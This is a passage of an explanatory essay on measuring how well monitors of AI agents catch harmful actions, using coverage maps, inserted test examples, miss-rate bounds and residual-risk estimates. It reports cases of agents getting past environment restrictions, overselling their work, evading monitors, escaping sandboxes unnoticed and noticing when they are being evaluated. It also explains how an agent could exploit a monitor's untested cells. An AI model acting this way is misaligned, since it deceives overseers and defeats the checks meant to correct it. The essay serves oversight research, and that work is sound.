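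An uncovered task can still involve a danger that is in the benchmark, because the agent may have received a suitable rule and failed to follow it. The researchers sorted the remaining unsafe cases by how, where and in what situation the error arose. In most environments, more than half were new kinds, and the rest were kinds already in the benchmark.

The audit finds gaps much more convincingly than it measures their size. The payment link mix-up is a real gap that a developer can fix, whether such failures make up 7% of the tasks or 70%. An organization could audit a monitor the same way, by generating harmful actions and looking at the ones the monitor's rules don't flag.

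### Coverage maps

Engineers who test computer chips also face more situations than anyone could list. They use coverage-driven verification, in which they describe the possible situations along several dimensions, divide these into cells, and generate random tests within each cell. According to Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), the method became standard for chips and is heavily used for self-driving vehicles. Yoav Hollander, who wrote the post, helped invent the method and now proposes it for AI agents.

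For a vehicle, the dimensions might be the manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic and the weather. For agents, Hollander suggests where an instruction came from, the kind of conflict between instructions, whether the action can be undone, and how far into its work the agent is. Testers can set all of these in advance, but they can only observe other dimensions afterwards, such as whether the agent states openly what it is doing.

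The number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Six dimensions with three values each have 729 combinations. Hollander recommends starting with pairs of dimensions and choosing the values of the other dimensions at random. Six dimensions form 15 pairs with nine cells each, or 135 cells in total, and every test covers 15 of them, one for each pair.

In each cell, the testers measure the escape rate, the share of tests in which a failure gets past the safeguards. Whatever decides that a failure occurred must be separate from the monitor, because otherwise the failures that the monitor misses would also be missing from the results. An invented map with two dimensions might look like this:

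| Source of the instruction | Can the action be undone? | Tests | Escapes | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| User | No | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Files supplied with the task | Yes | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Files supplied with the task | No | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Unknown website | Yes | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Unknown website | No | 0 | – | Unknown |

The overall escape rate is 2.5%, and catalogue coverage is 83% because five of the six cells have tests. Neither number shows that failures got past the safeguards in 4 of the 20 tests in the fourth row. With so few tests, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so the row needs more tests as well as better safeguards.

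An escape requires the agent to misbehave and the safeguards to miss it, so the escape rate depends on how often each happens. Hollander therefore recommends testing the agent without its monitor, the monitor alone on recorded violations, and the two together. If testers measure only the combination and the monitor is good, they may not notice that a new model misbehaves more often than the old one.

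Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026) proposes treating untested cells in a coverage map as risks and tracking them. It also proposes that testers consider adding a dimension to the map after each incident. Its example is the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised before the Hugging Face break-in. It argues that the board went undetected for months because no check for such a thing existed. However, one OpenAI team had noticed the board in May. Testers could add a dimension for the ways agents can communicate.

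Hollander calls his proposal an argument for importing a method, "not a result". No experiment has yet shown that coverage maps make agents safer. He concedes that nobody knows the right dimensions in advance and that tests covering months of an agent's work would create far too many combinations. He also chose his suggested dimensions for agents partly in hindsight, after studying an incident.

### Forty-seven prompts for one clause

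In that incident, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the task's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model got around the restrictions on its test environment and posted them on GitHub.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, addresses this situation. An explicit instruction from the person in charge outranks text that comes with a task, and the model should ask before it does something irreversible. OpenAI has also published tests for the document. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe 596 prompts on 225 focus areas and say that the prompts cover "all policy sections".

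In a post for Foretellix, Hollander counts the public prompts for each clause. The general clause about following the chain of command has 47. There are none for the clause about users who implicitly give authority to a tool's output, the four clauses on controlling side effects, or the two on asking for confirmation before an irreversible action. The prompts are concentrated on cases where the order of authority is clear, leaving out those where it is open to dispute.

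His count leaves out OpenAI's private tests, as he acknowledges. Guo and Wolfe say the public prompts are for text-only conversations and that OpenAI measures agents' behaviour internally. A zero in the public set therefore doesn't show that OpenAI never tested the clause. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company's existing evaluations had missed the failures it saw in this model, so the private tests evidently had gaps too.

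Guo and Wolfe describe their prompt set as a low-resolution view made up mostly of simple, everyday requests, and they warn that the scores aren't weighted by importance. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec on 87% of the prompts. That score doesn't measure compliance with the seven clauses that have no prompts.

After the incident, OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. Hollander objects that replays stay close to past incidents. A map would also include tests in which, for example, the conflict came later in the work or the forbidden action was a payment instead of a post.

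### Finding gaps and certifying safety

Hollander's count shows how useful a list can be for finding gaps. It didn't require access to the model or judging any answers, and anyone who looked would have seen the zeros before the incident. The zeros are useful even if the Model Spec omits many other dangers.

Some gaps are not worth filling. Rules for many of the 53 uncovered techniques in Virkud and colleagues' study would produce little except false alarms, and a team that treats every gap as urgent could neglect a weak rule that covers a more dangerous technique. It helps to record whether a gap exists because the danger can't arise in the system, because no good test exists, or because nobody has done the work yet.

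The same list must be much more thorough to certify that a system is safe. It must include every serious danger, with enough tests of each to show that the defences work against its different forms. An organization could more easily defend a narrower certificate stating that it tested each listed danger 300 times and found no escapes. By the rule of three used for rare harms, the escape rate for each danger is then probably below 1%, provided that real situations resemble the tests.

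That condition fails if an agent tries to get past the safeguards. In the invented map, a 2.5% escape rate might be a reasonable forecast for an agent that makes honest mistakes in the same mix of situations. An agent that wanted to do harm and knew the safeguards' weak points would choose the row with the 20% rate or the empty row. It might also recognize the tests and behave well in them, which would make every rate in the table too low.

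On the Foretellix blog, Hollander acknowledges that coverage-driven verification, which he considers excellent for preventing accidents, is less useful for security, because rates lose their meaning when an adversary always exploits the worst case. He proposes it for models that are already mostly well behaved. He thinks random tests may make it somewhat harder for a model to cheat, unless it is already highly capable of strategic deception, which he lists among the problems that verification leaves unsolved (Hollander, 2025). Against a model like that, the worst cell and the empty cells matter more than the average, and a low escape rate in testing is weak evidence that the model would behave the same way in use.

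## Estimating the risk that remains

To estimate residual risk from coverage, a company also needs estimates of the expected harm without a monitor, the detection rate and the chance of a timely response. Each of these requires its own evidence, and companies publish much less of it than evidence about coverage.

### How often agents do harm

The invented company's agents make 1,900 money transfers a month. If one transfer in 10,000 is harmful and costs $2,000, the expected harm without monitoring is 1,900 × 0.0001 × $2,000, or $380 a month. The company can work out the damage per harmful transfer from the size of its payments, but it will have much more difficulty establishing that the frequency is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000.

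Some of the best public evidence on how often agents misbehave comes from Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched about 8,600 real sessions for two kinds of misconduct. The first is overselling, in which an agent makes misleading claims about its work. For example, one agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. The second, which Zhang calls "monitor evasion", is weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code that nobody had approved. The table gives the share of sessions with severe cases.

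| Source of the sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own coding agents | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Zhang's team wrote a rubric for each behaviour with help from Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and revised it by hand. A language model then labelled whether each session contained the behaviour and whether the behaviour was severe, meaning flagrant or significant in its consequences.

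At most one of 3,671 sessions can round to 0.0%, so the rates of monitor evasion in the two sources differ by a factor of at least about 70. A company that used either rate to estimate evasion by its own agents could be badly wrong. The rates also can't be used to rank AI models because, as Zhang notes, each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data.

A judge's mistakes also distort the rate. If it finds 75% of the real cases and raises no false alarms, an observed rate of 1.5% means a true rate of 2%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a monitor for cheating by AI models against examples identified by hand, and still describes the rates it found as lower bounds. False alarms inflate the rate, and they matter most when misconduct is rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions will produce a rate of about 1% even if no agent did anything wrong. Transluce's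 judge probably doesn't have this problem with severe cases, because it found almost none in the lab's own sessions.

These are rates per session, and a severe case of overselling may do the user no harm. To estimate expected harm, a company must also estimate the damage. Anthropic has graded severity in real use by having a model score sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those in which people approved commands by hand.

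Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flags one session in 100, 2.4% of flagged sessions is 0.024% of all sessions, and any harm the pipeline missed would add to that. Users chose which of the two modes to use, so some of the difference between them may come from the work the users were doing.

### Inserting known examples

A company can estimate its monitor's detection rate by inserting examples that it knows to be harmful, much as researchers plant mutants in a program, and counting how many the monitor flags. The examples can go into copies of session records, so that nothing harmful runs. The company can't calculate the rate from its incident record, because most of the harmful actions that the monitor missed won't be in it.

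Each altered record needs to be compared with its unaltered original. If a monitor flags 90% of the altered sessions and 60% of the originals, many of its detections have nothing to do with the inserted action. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports an experiment on synthetic financial audit documents, with a clean version and a version containing an error for each of 100 companies. The monitoring results for the versions with errors were statistically indistinguishable from those for the clean versions. A detection rate calculated only from the faulty documents could still have looked respectable.

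The examples should otherwise be as close as possible to real records. The rules in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) are a useful model. The researchers hid from the scanner any instructions they had used to produce a violation, made up to three variants of each violation, and left the underlying task largely unchanged.

Suppose the monitor catches all 300 inserted examples. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. The rule works because a monitor that misses a share p of such actions catches 300 in a row with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1% and smaller for any higher p. The bound rises quickly with the number of misses:

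| Missed, out of 300 | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 examples without a miss. The bound also applies only to the mixture of examples in the test. If the 300 examples consist of 30 from each of ten classes of action, the upper bound for any one class is 9.5%, which is not very reassuring for a class like payments.

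### A good detector with 64% coverage

The invented company's monitor had 99.9% coverage by count but 64% when weighted by risk, because it examined none of the permission changes. If its miss rate is at the upper bound of 1% and every flag stops the action at once, the monitor averts 63.4% of the expected harm (0.64 × 0.99 × 1), so up to 36.6% remains. The table compares this result with the effects of three changes.

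| Situation | Coverage | Detection rate | Timely response | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested, with instant response | 64% | 99% | 100% | 36.6% |
| Perfect detector | 64% | 100% | 100% | 36.0% |
| Monitor connected to permission changes | 100% | 99% | 100% | 1.0% |
| As tested, but half the responses come too late | 64% | 99% | 50% | 68.3% |

A perfect detector would avert only another $6.40 of the $1,000 in expected monthly harm. Connecting the monitor to the permission changes would avert $356, if it is as accurate on them as on everything else. The company has no evidence of that yet because the monitor has never examined a permission change. It should insert some harmful ones to test the monitor before relying on the 1%.

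When half the responses come too late, speeding up responses is a better first step than extending coverage. Making every response timely would avert another 32% of the harm, compared with 18% for completing the coverage.

### How fast the response must be

Whether staff respond in time depends on the harm as well as on their speed. Suppose a company inserts ten examples without telling the people on duty, and measures how long they take to contain each one. The times are 4, 7, 9, 12, 18, 25, 40, 55, 90 and 600 minutes. Three of the ten responses were fast enough for harm that is complete within ten minutes, such as copying a confidential file. Eight were fast enough for harm that takes an hour, and all ten for a deletion that anyone can reverse within a month. The average response time of 86 minutes doesn't show these differences. With only ten trials, these proportions are also rough estimates.

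Sometimes the only way to improve the response enough is to monitor the agent while it is still working. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. After pausing its riskiest evaluations, AISI began monitoring evaluations in real time, one of the changes listed in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

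Later stages of review also lose cases. If a monitor flags 95% of the inserted examples, filters forward 80% of those, and human reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive, then about 68% of the examples lead to action.

### Published miss rates

Anthropic has published several miss rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. They differ mainly in where the harmful actions came from.

| Harmful actions in the test | Number | Missed | How Anthropic knew they were harmful |
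|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | An employee refused the action or someone flagged it later |
| Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | The developers built them to be harmful |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | The experimenters wrote them to be clearly dangerous |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Not given | 12%, then 7% after changes | Apollo built them to be harmful |

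Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but with only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 9% to 30%. The range for the 1,000 generated cases is about 4% to 7%. The ranges don't overlap, so chance alone doesn't explain why the classifier did worse on real cases. The generated leaks were clearly forbidden, whereas judging the real cases required working out what the user had agreed to.

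Apollo inserted its attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the changes helped with attacks of this general type. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

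Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could make Claude Code do something harmful, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without auto mode, so there was almost nothing left for the monitor to catch. The result is encouraging evidence that the models resist such instructions, but it is almost no use for estimating the monitor's detection rate.

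Companies publish less about monitors that review sessions afterwards. GovAI, a policy research organization, notes in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that Anthropic reports how many synthetic attacks its monitors flag, but not how many reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every session that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

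### The chance of a new kind of incident

All these estimates cover only harm that somebody thought to test for. The company can't insert examples of a danger nobody has imagined, but its incident record contains some evidence about how often such dangers will appear.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a company has recorded 200 incidents and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the next incident has about a 12/200, or 6%, chance of being a new kind.

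This works because an incident removed at random from the record has a 6% chance of being one of the 12. If it is, the other 199 include none of the same kind. The next incident will also be compared with a record of about 200, so the chance that it is of a new kind should also be about 6%.

If the company has written a detection rule for every kind of incident in its record, its catalogue coverage of that record is 100%, but about 6% of future incidents would still be of a kind with no rule. The estimate doesn't predict how harmful those incidents would be. It also depends on how finely the company divides incidents into kinds. If merging some categories leaves only four unique incidents, the estimate drops to 2% even though the agents haven't changed.

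### Böhme's use of the estimate in fuzzing

Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, applied this method to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (2018) treats each input like an animal caught in an ecological survey. The input's species is the part of the program's behaviour that it exercises, such as a path through the code.

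Fuzzing often finds no fault, and the tester must still decide whether to stop. Lee and Böhme distinguish two probabilities in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input will reveal anything new, whether a fault or an unexplored part of the program. The residual risk is the chance that it will reveal a new fault. Since a new fault counts as something new, the residual risk can't exceed the discovery probability. The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability therefore serves as an estimated upper limit on the residual risk, even when the tester has never seen a fault. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches the method for this case.

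In one of Böhme's examples, the estimated discovery probability fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after a full day. Statement coverage doesn't estimate how much more the same kind of testing is likely to find.

"Residual risk" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the estimate. It is a probability per input, leaves out damage, and covers only what the same fuzzer would find by continuing. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme proposes that a security assessor use it to estimate the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the assessor missed. The estimate applies only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a tool no more efficient than the assessor's, and Böhme wants security certificates to state such conditions.

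### Ranking tools by coverage

Comparing monitors by coverage takes less work than measuring what they detect, but it may rank them differently. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) tested the equivalent comparison for fuzzers, running ten of them on 24 programs for 23 hours at a time, with 20 repetitions. The amount of code a fuzzer covered correlated very strongly with the number of bugs it found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found gave rather different orders, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of the programs.

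This seemed to show that coverage was a poor way to choose between good tools. Four years later, Böhme and three colleagues found another explanation. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split the programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. Rankings by coverage were much the same on both halves, while rankings by bugs agreed only weakly because there are so few bugs. Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. In Magma, a collection of programs designed for counting bugs, coverage and bug counts predicted equally well.

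Harmful actions by agents are rare too, so a company that compares two monitors by the real incidents each one caught last year may mostly be measuring luck. The fuzzers in the 2022 study all used the same oracle, a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs, so they differed mainly in which code and inputs they reached. But two monitors can also differ in judgement, which coverage doesn't measure. A company could reasonably use coverage to compare two installations of the same monitor, but it needs inserted examples of harmful actions to choose between different monitors.

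### When the examples are not independent or realistic

The 1% bound assumes that the 300 examples are independent. Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the test has only about 72 independent observations, and the upper bound on the success rate is 4% instead of 0.4%. A company that makes 300 examples by rewording ten has the same problem.

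The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that incidents are independent. Suppose 100 of the 200 recorded incidents came from one faulty software update. Those 100 are really one event, and counting them once would make the 12 unique incidents about 12% of the record instead of 6%. Fuzzing has a similar problem because many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that looked promising.

A more serious assumption is that the inserted examples resemble real harmful actions. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful synthetic attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. A company using the method with the 0.2% miss rate would have a 55% chance of catching all 300 examples and reporting an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. If real cases were like those with the 23% miss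 rate, the harm remaining at 64% coverage would be 51%, rather than the 36.6% calculated from the 1% bound.

More examples of the same type can't correct this, because the bound accounts only for random sampling error. According to AISI, showing that synthetic attacks represent real harmful activity is a difficult, unsolved problem. Until it is solved, a company can make examples in several ways and report the worst result along with the average. It can also check the synthetic results against any real cases it has, as Anthropic can with its 52.

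### Whether older detection rates still hold

A detection rate is specific to a pairing of agent and monitor. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that the share of runs that went uncaught varied across many pairs of models. Replacing the agent's model can therefore change the detection rate even if the monitor stays the same.

Recent models seem to be making agents harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which AISI published on 2 December, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

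凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, describes a simulated test in which AISI had models try to escape a sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. Earlier models escaped without triggering an alarm in fewer than 15% of the attempts they carried out. The share was 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for a newer model that AISI didn't identify.

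The 45% comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, in the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, so it isn't the miss rate of a monitor in ordinary use. It also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those, about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. In the estimate of residual risk, refusals lower the frequency of harmful actions but don't change the detection rate. A model can raise the 45% by being harder to detect or better at escaping, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

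Even so, continuing to use a detection rate from older models would be unwise. If a company measured an 85% detection rate on last year's agents and the rate for this year's is 55%, the remaining harm at 64% coverage rises from 46% to 65%.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning face a related difficulty, because they have less to read when the model needs to write less down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was at most about six minutes.

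*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The effect on residual risk depends on the size of each change. Suppose a new model attempts half as many harmful actions, but the detection rate drops from 90% to 60%. With full coverage and instant response, the harm that gets through doubles, from 10% of what the old model attempted to 20% (half of 40%).

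The estimate also assumes that agents behave the same whether or not they expect a monitor, which is doubtful. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Inserted examples are fixed in advance, so they can't represent an agent that adapts to the monitor. Neither the 1% bound nor the Good-Turing estimate holds for such an agent, because both assume that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

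Monitors are still useful. The monitor in AISI's test caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring valuable where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the ability to track what agents are doing as increasingly critical, because developers can't yet guarantee how agents will behave. But AISI sees no sign that the trend towards harder monitoring will reverse by itself, so a company should repeat its detection tests whenever it adopts a new model.

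### What a coverage statement should disclose

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It adds that the attacks must resemble real ones. These recommendations supply most of what an outsider needs to estimate c, d and r. Adding the expected harm, H, gives a minimum list:

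1. For c, the company should state what it counted, which systems and models the total includes, and what record other than the monitor's own supplied that total. It should give coverage separately for each class of action and list the classes that the monitor doesn't examine.
2. For H, it should give the expected number of harmful actions in each class and the average damage, as ranges, with the source of both. If a language model labelled the cases, the company should say how often people agreed with it.
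3. For d, it should give the number of inserted examples and the number missed in each class, with the upper bound, and explain how it made them. The statement should name the versions of the agent and the monitor, give the date of the test, and include the false alarm rate on unaltered sessions.
4. For r, it should report how many inserted examples reached a reviewer, how many the reviewer escalated, and how long containment took, compared with the time each kind of harm takes.
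5. For harm that belongs to no listed class, and is therefore missing from the sum, it should report how many recorded incidents were the only one of their kind.

The invented company could make such a statement in a few sentences. It could report that its monitor examined 99.9% of last month's 100,000 actions but none of the 100 permission changes, which account for an expected $36 to $3,600 of harm. It could add that the monitor caught all 300 harmful edits and transfers that the company inserted as tests, and blocked each one before it ran, but that nobody has yet tested it on permission changes. It could also say that it has too few recorded incidents to estimate the chance of a new kind of incident.
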